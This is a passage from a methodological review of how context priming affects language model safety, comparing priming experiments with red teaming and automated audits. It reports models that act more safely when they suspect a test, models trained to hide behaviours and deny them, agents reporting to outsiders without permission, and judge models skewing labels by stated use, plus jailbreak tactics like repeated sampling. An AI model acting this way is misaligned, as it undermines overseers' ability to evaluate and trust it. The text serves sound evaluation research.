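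### Errors by the judge

A judge that mislabels replies also distorts the measured rates. Its sensitivity is the share of misaligned replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it correctly passes. The rate it reports is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

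In their human audit of 320 replies, Liu and colleagues found that their judge had a sensitivity of 0.851 and a specificity of 0.989. Among the audited replies to finance demonstrations, the judge flagged 27.5%, so the corrected rate is

(0.275 + 0.989 − 1) / (0.851 + 0.989 − 1) = 0.264 / 0.840 = 31.4%

Human reviewers found 31.3%, but this figure came from the same audit as the judge's error rates, so it isn't independent evidence that the correction works. For sports demonstrations, the judge and the reviewers both found 26.3%, but the correction raises the estimate too high, to 30.0%. For finance documents, the judge flagged nothing, and the formula gives −1.3%, which is impossible.

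The error rates are estimates, with 95% intervals of 0.732 to 0.953 for sensitivity and 0.976 to 1 for specificity. Across those ranges, the corrected finance figure could be from 27% to 38%, and the small sample of replies adds further uncertainty.

A judge that makes errors at the same rates in both conditions shrinks the measured difference between them. With these error rates, a true difference of 36 points would appear as about 30. The distortion is greater for rare behaviour, because false alarms can outnumber real cases. If a prime raised the true rate of unsafe replies from 0.1% to 1%, this judge would report a rise from 1.2% to 1.9%, and the odds ratio would appear to be 1.7 instead of 10.

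The judge's error rate may differ between conditions. Liu and colleagues had a person check 80 replies from their later experiments, deliberately including hard cases. The reviewer found 34 misaligned replies, but the judge had flagged only 14 of them. All 20 misses came from conditions that encouraged the model to continue harmful text. When Gemini was instructed to continue, the judge caught only 2 of 11. This sample can't be used to estimate the judge's overall sensitivity, but it shows that the 0.851 figure may not apply to every condition. These misses made the effect look smaller, whereas a judge that missed more cases in the baseline would make it look larger.

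The measured effect can be distorted if the judge is shown the prime. Dai and Patel gave their classifier only the final request and reply, so the demonstrations could not influence it directly. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that the increasingly adversarial context in their long conversations may have affected their classifier's labels. They used one automatic classifier without human checks, so some of the measured decline could come from the classifier.

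### Models that recognise the experiment

Language models' training data include textbook accounts of famous psychology experiments and their results. A model that reproduces a human effect may therefore be imitating the expected result rather than showing the effect itself. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) varied two features of each experiment to distinguish these possibilities.

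In the named condition, the system prompt identified the experiment, for example as a replication of Solomon Asch's conformity study. In the blind condition, the same task appeared as routine work. Bose also used a familiar textbook version and a new version with the same structure but invented content. If an effect appears only when the experiment is named, the model may be reproducing the expected result. If the effect disappears with new content, the model may have memorised the original.

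In Asch's experiment, a participant judges which of three lines is the same length as a fourth, after several actors all give the same wrong answer. Bose replaced the actors with five scripted messages. The new version also replaced the lines with strings of symbols. The table shows how often each model gave the group's wrong answer.

| Model | Familiar, blind | Familiar, named | New, blind | New, named |
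|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Only GPT-OSS conformed, and only when the prompt named the experiment. In some of these replies, it stated the right answer and then gave the group's answer. The 39.2% in the last column is close to the roughly 37% Bose cites for people, so a study that tested only that condition would have looked like a successful replication.

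Llama 3.3 conformed more when the named experiment also came with a sentence describing the model as cooperative and valuing group harmony. It then gave the wrong answer 46.2% of the time in the familiar version and 3.8% in the new one. This suggests the model was recalling Asch's experiment, but the symbol task was also harder for the Llama models, so the two versions are less comparable.

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number mentioned earlier. Bose measured it on an index where 0 means the number has no influence and 1 means the estimate follows it completely. For GPT-OSS, the index was 0 for familiar facts and 0.90 to 1.01 for invented quantities, and naming the experiment made little difference. People score about 0.49. Bose notes that using the earlier number may be reasonable when the prompt contains no other information about an invented quantity.

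Framing experiments describe the same choice in terms of gains or losses. People choose a sure option over a gamble about 50 percentage points more often when the wording emphasises gains. For GPT-OSS, the difference was 2 points in both blind versions. When the prompt named the experiment, the difference rose to 62 points for the familiar scenario and 79 for the new one. Memory of the textbook figures can't explain why the effect was larger for the new scenario, but the model could still have learned the general result in training and applied it. Each version used only one scenario, so the gap between 62 and 79 could come from the particular scenarios used.

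Naming an experiment may also hint at the expected behaviour, since a prompt that mentions conformity suggests conforming even to a model that has never encountered Asch's work. Bose proposes testing this with a false label, such as calling the conformity task an anchoring study, but has not yet done so. The experiments do not show whether a model can recognise an unnamed experiment from its structure. This matters for priming studies of safety, which rarely name the experiment but may reuse requests from public test sets. Comparing results on those requests with results on newly written ones would show how much the findings depend on familiar material.

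### Refusals that change the sample

In one experiment, Bose asked GPT-OSS to divide points between its own group and another that differed only in something trivial. The model often refused. For the textbook groups, which differ in their taste in paintings, refusals rose from 14.4% in the blind condition to 23.8% in the named one. For invented groups assigned by a coin toss, they fell from 19.4% to 10.0%. Describing the model as cooperative or sceptical kept refusals below 5% in every version.

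Bose could calculate favouritism only from the replies that divided the points, and the number of replies excluded differed between conditions. Such exclusions can change the measured rate even when the underlying tendency stays the same. Suppose a model would favour its own group in 40 of 100 replies if it always answered, but it refuses 24 times. If all 24 of those replies would have shown favouritism, the measured rate is 16/76, or 21%. If none of them would have, it is 40/76, or 53%.

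This problem affects experiments that measure what a model says once it has agreed to answer, but not those where refusal is itself the outcome, as in most studies of harmful compliance. A safer approach is to report refusals as a separate outcome and calculate the highest and lowest rates possible given the missing answers. Bose's software at first misclassified refusals as formatting errors, because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model had used curly ones.

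Filtering out incoherent replies can cause the same bias. In an early finance test, Liu and colleagues' judge excluded 20 of 128 replies after documents but 3 of 128 after demonstrations. Their main results keep excluded replies in the total and count them as not misaligned. Without the coherence filter, the gap between demonstrations and documents grows from 30.0 to 34.4 points for finance and from 31.6 to 33.4 for sports, so the filter did not create the effect.

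### Models that suspect a test

A model can also treat a prompt as a test without recognising the particular experiment. Bose cites earlier work in which reasoning models refused more when they appeared to treat the prompt as an audit, and complied more when they treated a request as hypothetical. They carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised the prompt as unreal.

If both primes lead the model to suspect a test equally, the suspicion shifts the baseline, possibly towards a floor or ceiling. The problem is more serious if one prime looks more like a test than the other. For example, three unsafe actions followed by a choice of four options may seem more artificial than three routine actions followed by the same choice. The difference in behaviour would then combine the effect of the unsafe actions with the effect of suspicion.

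To check whether one prime makes the model suspect a test more often than the other, an experimenter could copy each conversation, ask the model in the copy whether it looks like a test, and then discard the copy. The question itself could prompt suspicion, but it should do so after both primes. If suspicion is more common after one prime, the experimenter could rewrite the primes until the rates match. For reasoning models, it would also help to compare how often their reasoning mentions a test after each prime.

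### Differences between model versions

A measured effect may apply only to one release of a model. Armstrong tested three versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In the base version, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely in 74% of question pairs. That share fell to 52% in the original instruction-tuned version and 12% in a later one built on the same base model. The later version had almost the same name and size, but it responded in the opposite direction on most pairs. Lower numerical precision made little difference in the five models Armstrong checked.

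Other researchers can repeat an experiment on an open model by downloading the same weights. Commercial developers can change a model without changing its name, so Liu and colleagues recorded the date of each run and kept the original replies. Rodríguez Salgado used dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but preview versions of the two Gemini models.

Results can also vary when the condition stays the same. *History Anchors* reports two results for Opus 4.7 in one condition, 91% and about 70%. The gap is about 1.5 in log-odds, as large as the effect of the consistency sentence on GPT-4o mini.

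### The bias towards publishing large effects

Published effects tend to be too large if researchers are more likely to report striking results. Suppose an effect is truly 5 percentage points and many teams measure it with a standard error of 5 points. Only about 17% of them would find a statistically significant increase. If only those teams published, the average published effect would be about 12.5 points, two and a half times the true size.

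Mahowald and colleagues could check 73 papers on priming in people for signs of selective reporting. The safety studies are much newer and more varied, so the amount of bias in their results is hard to estimate. Researchers can also easily try dozens of prompts on a language model and report only the one that works. Choosing requests or models that respond strongly can also raise the average effect, even when a paper openly describes the choice. Liu and colleagues, for example, built their main experiments around a model they describe as susceptible, and left bad medical advice out of the main text because it had only a weak effect.

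Some of these papers provide evidence against simple selective reporting. Liu and colleagues also reported results for models that showed no effect, and repeated their main comparison with ten new sets of examples. For finance demonstrations, the original set made 40.0% of coherent replies misaligned, compared with 32.4% across the new sets. For sports demonstrations, the rate rose from 27.0% to 33.8%. A single set of examples could therefore give a figure that was too high or too low.

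Bose fixed the design before collecting data. One experiment tested the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue a project because of money already spent, and Bose reported essentially no effect in any condition. Bose also released the data from two experiments that had not worked as intended, but dropped a planned overall score after seeing the results because it hid differences between experiments. That may have been sensible, but readers can judge such changes only when a paper discloses them. If researchers specified the primes, targets and main comparison in advance and published the results for every model tested, readers could more easily tell a typical effect from the largest one.

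## Comparison with red teaming

Red teaming means searching for inputs that make a system behave badly. The people or models doing the search can change anything between attempts, including the request, the story around it and the earlier turns. A priming experiment changes one feature of the context and keeps the rest the same. The two methods therefore estimate different quantities, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

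### An average and a maximum

Let *p<sub>i</sub>*(A) be the probability of an unsafe answer to request *i* after prime A, and *p<sub>i</sub>*(B) the probability after prime B. A priming experiment estimates the average of *p<sub>i</sub>*(A) − *p<sub>i</sub>*(B) over all requests. A red team looks for any combination of request and context with a high probability of an unsafe answer, and usually stops once it finds one.

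In this invented example, a prime has no average effect on 200 requests but makes two of them very dangerous:

| Requests | Unsafe after B | Unsafe after A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 sensitive requests | 1% | 90% |
| 198 other requests | 2% | 1.1% |
| Average of all 200 | 1.99% | 1.99% |

The small drop in unsafe answers across the other 198 requests cancels the huge rise in the two sensitive ones. A red team that tried each request several times after prime A would soon notice those two requests. An experimenter who sampled one answer per request would expect about four unsafe answers after A, two of them from the sensitive requests, but could not tell those two from chance failures.

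Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a real case of this in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, although they varied the model's sampling settings instead of its context. They sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models and sampled 49 replies per prompt under each of 49 settings. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures (the settings that make replies most random). But as the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally, so the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose.

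### When attack success rates can be compared

Red teams often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many studies instead report the share of harmful goals achieved, and that these studies allow different numbers of attempts per goal. The researchers set two conditions for comparing such rates. Conceptual coherence means the underlying quantities are worth comparing, as one-year survival under two treatments would be. Measurement validity means the reported rates measure those quantities accurately.

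Their main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an earlier one. The new attack could draw on 392 replies per prompt, while the earlier one had a single reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one in 392 is

1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup> = 0.98

so the number of attempts could explain the whole gap. To see how far repetition alone can go, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain prompts to Llama 2 7B, with no attack, and sampled 50 replies to each at a high temperature. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study of the same prompts had reached 88% with a similar number of attempts, though with a different judge.

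Success rates can also be invalid because the prompts are not harmful. That set includes ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly did. Judges add further errors. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a comparison in which the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

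Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to red teaming that aims only to prove a failure exists. One confirmed harmful reply is enough to show that the model can produce it, so there is no need to compare rates.

### Whether priming experiments meet the same conditions

A paired priming experiment meets the first condition almost automatically, as long as both primes precede the same targets on the same model, with the same number of samples. Only the prime then differs between the two measurements. This no longer holds when researchers compare effects between studies with different baselines, or between models using requests chosen by testing one of them. Jordan, for example, kept only requests that Claude Opus 5 had refused at least once, so the sample suits that model better than the other eight.

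Even then, a single pair of primes may not represent the feature that the experimenter cares about, so coherence also calls for many pairs.

The second condition is no easier to meet in priming experiments than in red teaming, because pairing leaves two problems unsolved. The judge's errors can differ between the two primes, as they did between conditions in Liu and colleagues' follow-up check. The requests may also be less harmful than they look, or unlike those that real users send.

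### Instructions that steer the red team

Context affects red teams as well as the models they attack. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, using a design close to a priming experiment. They took instructions from five real red-teaming exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. One AI model used the same method to attack five target models, and one judge labelled the 20,812 usable results.

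Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions explicitly defined harm and 18.7% when they did not. Both features belonged to the original instructions, so these comparisons rest on only five texts, which also differ in other ways. The evidence is better for the level of detail, which Feffer and colleagues varied themselves. Its overall effect was small, but the success rate for physical harm on one target, GLM-5.2, fell from 13.9% with the broadest wording to about 5% with more specific wording.

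In their regression, a typical difference between kinds of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical difference between target models. Both figures are rough because there were only three kinds of harm and five models, but they suggest that a low success rate can reflect the instructions nearly as much as the model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". A priming experiment has the same limit, since it can only test the primes that someone thought to write.

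### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a test finds no harmful replies at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the value of this result with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a lower ratio favours the acceptable model. If an unsafe model gives harmful replies at rate *p<sub>u</sub>* and an acceptable one at rate *p<sub>s</sub>*, the ratio for *n* independent prompts with no harmful reply is

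[(1 − *p<sub>u</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>s</sub>*)]<sup>*n*</sup>

For rates of 0.1% and 0.05% and 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test set, this gives

(0.999 / 0.9995)<sup>520</sup> = 0.77

Someone who thought the model equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable would now put the chance that it is unsafe at 44%. One harmful reply in 520 would give a ratio of 1.54 and raise that chance to 61%, so neither result is strong evidence.

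Clean results are far more informative about common harms than about rare ones. If the unsafe rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, the same 520 clean prompts give a likelihood ratio of 0.07 and lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 7%. If the acceptable rate is always half the unsafe rate, reducing the odds tenfold takes 458 clean prompts when the unsafe rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. Prompts that paraphrase one another provide less evidence. If they come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between replies in a family, 520 prompts provide only as much evidence as about 153 independent ones.

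Kaur extends the argument to attackers who adapt. Let *q<sub>u</sub>* be the chance that a whole red-teaming campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and *q<sub>s</sub>* the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is (1 − *q<sub>u</sub>*)/(1 − *q<sub>s</sub>*). If *q<sub>u</sub>* is 90% and *q<sub>s</sub>* is 10%, the ratio is 0.11, so a single failed campaign is good evidence of safety. If both are 90%, the ratio is 1, and the failure is no evidence about whether the model is safe. Success would be equally uninformative, because its ratio, *q<sub>u</sub>*/*q<sub>s</sub>*, is also 1. It would still prove that this model can produce the harmful reply, but an acceptable model could too.

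An attack success rate alone therefore can't show how useful a test is. Kaur recommends also running the procedure on a model known to have the problem, as a positive control, and estimating how often it succeeds against an acceptable model. The second is harder because someone has to decide which models are acceptable. A campaign counts as one trial, however many messages it contains, because each attempt builds on the last.

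### The same argument for priming experiments

A priming experiment that finds no effect is also informative if it was likely to detect a real one. Suppose, for illustration, that an experiment detects an effect in 80% of susceptible models and falsely reports one in 5% of the rest. A null result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.95, meaning it is 0.21 times as likely in a susceptible model as in one that isn't. If the experiment were so small that it detected only 20% of real effects, the ratio would be 0.84, and a null result would be very weak evidence. Running the same primes on a model already known to respond to them would show which of these cases is closer.

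A large effect can also be uninformative if safe and unsafe models would both show it. Deng and colleagues measured a large shift when they removed a danger from the conversation, but any good model should show such a shift, so it does not separate safe models from unsafe ones. Similarly, telling a model to stay consistent with past misconduct may measure obedience more than safety. Researchers would need evidence that models with worse behaviour elsewhere also show larger effects before treating a priming effect as a safety score.

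Rare harms are especially difficult to study with priming experiments because these experiments compare two rates. According to Kaur, requiring 299 prompts without a harmful answer is enough to keep the chance of passing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%. Detecting a difference between 1% and 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts in each group. By the same calculation, detecting a prime that doubled the rate from 0.05% to 0.1% would take about 37,000 answers after each prime. Pairing answers to the same request would reduce this number only slightly, because a request would rarely produce a harmful answer after both primes.

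### Audits in which a model chooses the turns

Automated auditing tools share some features with both methods. Anthropic released one, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction describing a situation, and an auditor model then plays the user, invents tools and their results, and selects each next message. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and has now handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

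Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) present a related tool, Bloom, which generates many scenarios for a behaviour the researcher has already chosen and estimates how often it occurs. They suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure it. Bloom's rate is an average over its scenarios, so it does not identify which part of a scenario caused the behaviour.

| | Priming experiment | Red teaming | Automated audit |
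|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Only effects of features chosen in advance | Can find unexpected failures | Can find unexpected failures near its seeds |
| Causal attribution | Good if the primes match well | Weak | Weak unless a rerun changes one factor |
| Cost | Cheap to run, slow to design | High when people do the work | Mostly model time and reading transcripts |
| Repeatability | High with fixed text and weights | Low, since attackers differ | Moderate |
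| Rare harms | Poor without very large samples | Good if the search is well aimed | Depends on the seeds |
| Realism | Often low | Varies | Moderate, and improving |
| Resistance to training on the test | Low for published items | High if attackers keep adapting | Moderate, since each run is new |

### Evidence on the main differences

Discovery is difficult to measure because nobody knows how many faults a model has. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by training 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An investigator model then had ten guesses at the behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool, a helper model that wrote many varied texts for the target to complete.

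Adding Petri transcripts lowered the overall success rate to 30.9%. The transcripts helped with one behaviour, undue deference to users, which the investigator identified in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But for a concern with animal welfare, successes fell from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the limited benefit partly to Petri's default seeds, which focus on a narrow set of dramatic situations. A priming experiment could not have done this task, because the experimenter must name a behaviour before measuring it.

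Human red teaming is expensive. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 paid workers attacked combinations of model and task, usually with a bounty of $510 per combination. Their success rate was 36.2% against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against a version trained to resist such attacks. By contrast, the dose-and-lag experiment proposed earlier would take 3,800 conversations, which a computer can run unattended, though someone still has to write and check the primes.

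Gupta and colleagues found that Bloom's rates were mostly stable across three runs of the same configuration, even though the runs generated different conversations. Changing the model that played the user made a bigger difference. When GPT-5 played the user, one deliberately altered target scored about 1 point apart from the normal model on a ten-point scale, compared with about 6 points when other models played the user.

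Researchers can make audits more comparable by borrowing from paired designs. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) ran Petri with the same 1,500 combinations of seed and failure mode on each version of a model and analysed the paired differences. One method of filtering training data appeared slightly better than no filtering in audits of up to 30 turns, but slightly worse in audits of up to 10. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) switched off Petri's ability to go back, so each audit had a single branch, and added reworded seeds to make the results depend less on exact phrasing. In both studies, the auditor still wrote its messages in response to the target, so the contexts were not matched as primes are.

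Realism matters because models can behave better when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), more realistic seeds and a filter for implausible messages cut the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested by a median of 47%. Some models also took less initiative, but apparently because they overlooked the subtler opportunities for misconduct. A later add-on runs audits with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software. Many priming experiments are further from ordinary use because they rely on short invented histories and multiple-choice answers. Ding and colleagues show that a fixed target can also follow a realistic context, by copying a real coding session and asking questions in the copy.

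Any published test can end up in training data. If a developer trains a model to refuse the exact targets in a priming experiment, the model will refuse them after both primes, and the priming effect will disappear even if the model is just as sensitive to context as before. Testing with new primes and targets would reveal this. Auditors that write new conversations are harder to train against, but it is still possible. In AuditBench, the gains from the best tools largely disappeared on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training not to confess it.

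### Rare failures and small changes in wording

Both methods can miss rare harms if each request gets only a few attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, at least one reply was harmful for 74.0% of them.

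Sampling on that scale is slow, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's activations to create an unsafe version, sampled from that, and weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, if the unsafe version gives a reply one time in 10 and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each appearance counts as a thousandth. The results matched those of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. An experimenter could use this method to estimate the risk after each of two primes, which would make rare harms much easier to study. However, it requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single-turn requests and models without a reasoning stage.

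They also estimated the risk for 25 ordinary rewordings of most requests. For one request, the most dangerous rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about one in eight million to 28%. An experiment that uses one wording per request could miss such a failure.

Some researchers try to predict the worst request a model will receive after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this from small test sets, and Angell and colleagues build on its approach. If one request in 1,000 carries a risk above some threshold, a model that receives 1,000 requests has a 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 63%, chance of receiving at least one such request. Angell and colleagues' forecasts matched the held-out requests well, but they had split the rewordings at random, so most of the held-out requests closely resembled requests in the test set. Real attackers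 may send requests unlike any in the test set.

### Studies that used both approaches

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have run both a full priming experiment and a separate red-teaming exercise on the same models and behaviours and compared the results. Two projects connected with Anthropic come close, because they searched for a failure and then varied its context.

In its first Petri study, Anthropic audited 14 models with 111 seeds. Some models, acting as agents inside fictional companies, tried to report apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. Anthropic then tested seven models on versions of the scenario that each had one factor removed. Reporting depended on how much autonomy the system prompt gave the model, whether company leaders were involved and how serious the wrongdoing was. Removing autonomy usually had the largest effect. Some models reported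 even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets, which suggests that they were partly responding to the structure of the story. Petri's auditor writes each conversation as it goes, so the versions also differed in ways other than the removed factor.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) achieved a closer match in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. While reviewing audit transcripts, they noticed that a Claude model acting as judge sometimes gave the wrong label to another model's refusal. To find out why, they kept 18 transcripts fixed and changed one sentence about how the labels would be used. Every transcript showed a model refusing its operator's instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The table shows how often two judges gave the wrong label.

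| Stated use of the labels | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" examples will discourage refusals | 74.4% | 85.6% |
| "Compliant" examples will discourage compliance | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| No stated use | not listed here | 27.8% |

The stated use does not affect the correct label, so this shift is unwarranted. For Mythos Preview, the first sentence raised the error rate by 58 points compared with the neutral baseline of no stated use, and the second lowered it by 11. The audit alone could not have shown that the expected consequence caused the shift.

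The evidence is limited because the 90 judgements per condition come from only 18 transcripts. Lynch and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals from the individual judgements, which probably makes the intervals too narrow. They also chose transcripts about causes that Claude models tend to defend, and caution against using them to rank developers. The same caution applies to their audit results, since they refined the scenarios against particular models and ran each scenario only 20 times per model.

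Their finding also affects automated red teaming. When they asked Petri's auditor to label the conversation it had just conducted, Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs with the first kind of consequence and in none with the second. A judge whose context reveals how its verdict will be used may therefore distort the success rate.

### From a failure to its cause

The two methods work best in sequence. Suppose a red team gets the invented factory assistant to restart the conveyor belt before the inspector has signed it off. Earlier in the conversation, the assistant had skipped a check and the user had said that a lorry was waiting. Either of these could have caused the restart, or something else could have.

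As with Li and colleagues' edited conversations, the experimenter first needs unedited replays for comparison, and should leave the original failure out of the count. The next step is to replace one part at a time with a neutral version, and then both together. The results might look like this:

| Version of the conversation | Unsafe answers in 100 new runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 62 |
| No waiting lorry | 58 |
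| Earlier check carried out | 14 |
| Both changes | 12 |

Here the skipped check accounts for most of the failure, and the lorry makes little difference. Some parts have an effect only together, as Chowdhury and colleagues found with role-play prompts, so it is important to run every combination. The conversation must also stay coherent after the replacements.

This explains one conversation. To find out whether skipped checks cause failures more generally, the experimenter would write matched primes on other subjects and test them with many new requests. The effect could be large in this conversation and close to zero on average, as in the example of the two sensitive requests. In that case, the developer should look for what those requests have in common instead of dismissing the failure.

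Priming results can also guide red teaming. If priming experiments show that an unsafe action has more influence when it comes last, a red team can concentrate on prompts with that order. After changing the model, the developer needs to run both tests again. The matched primes show whether the known cause has weakened, and a new search shows whether other inputs still produce the same failure.

### Attackers do not hold context fixed

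Red teamers have a strong objection to experiments that change one feature at a time. A real attacker reads each reply, changes several things at once and keeps whatever works, so these experiments are weak evidence of how the model will hold up under attack. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) supports this view. It describes defences that almost never failed against fixed attacks but failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted to them.

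As the objection says, a small priming effect is not evidence that a model will resist an attacker, and developers should not present it as such. But the freedom to adapt that makes red-team attacks effective also makes it hard to identify why they worked. After an attack, an experimenter can replay the transcript with one part changed to test that part's effect. Experimenters can also vary adaptation itself, as Tang and colleagues did when they compared an adaptive user with a scripted one.

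Context can also cause harm when nobody is attacking, such as when an agent reads its own log after a mistake or takes over another model's unfinished work. Because no opponent is searching for the worst possible wording, a developer mostly needs to know the average effect over realistic logs, although a few logs could still be dangerous even when the average effect is small.
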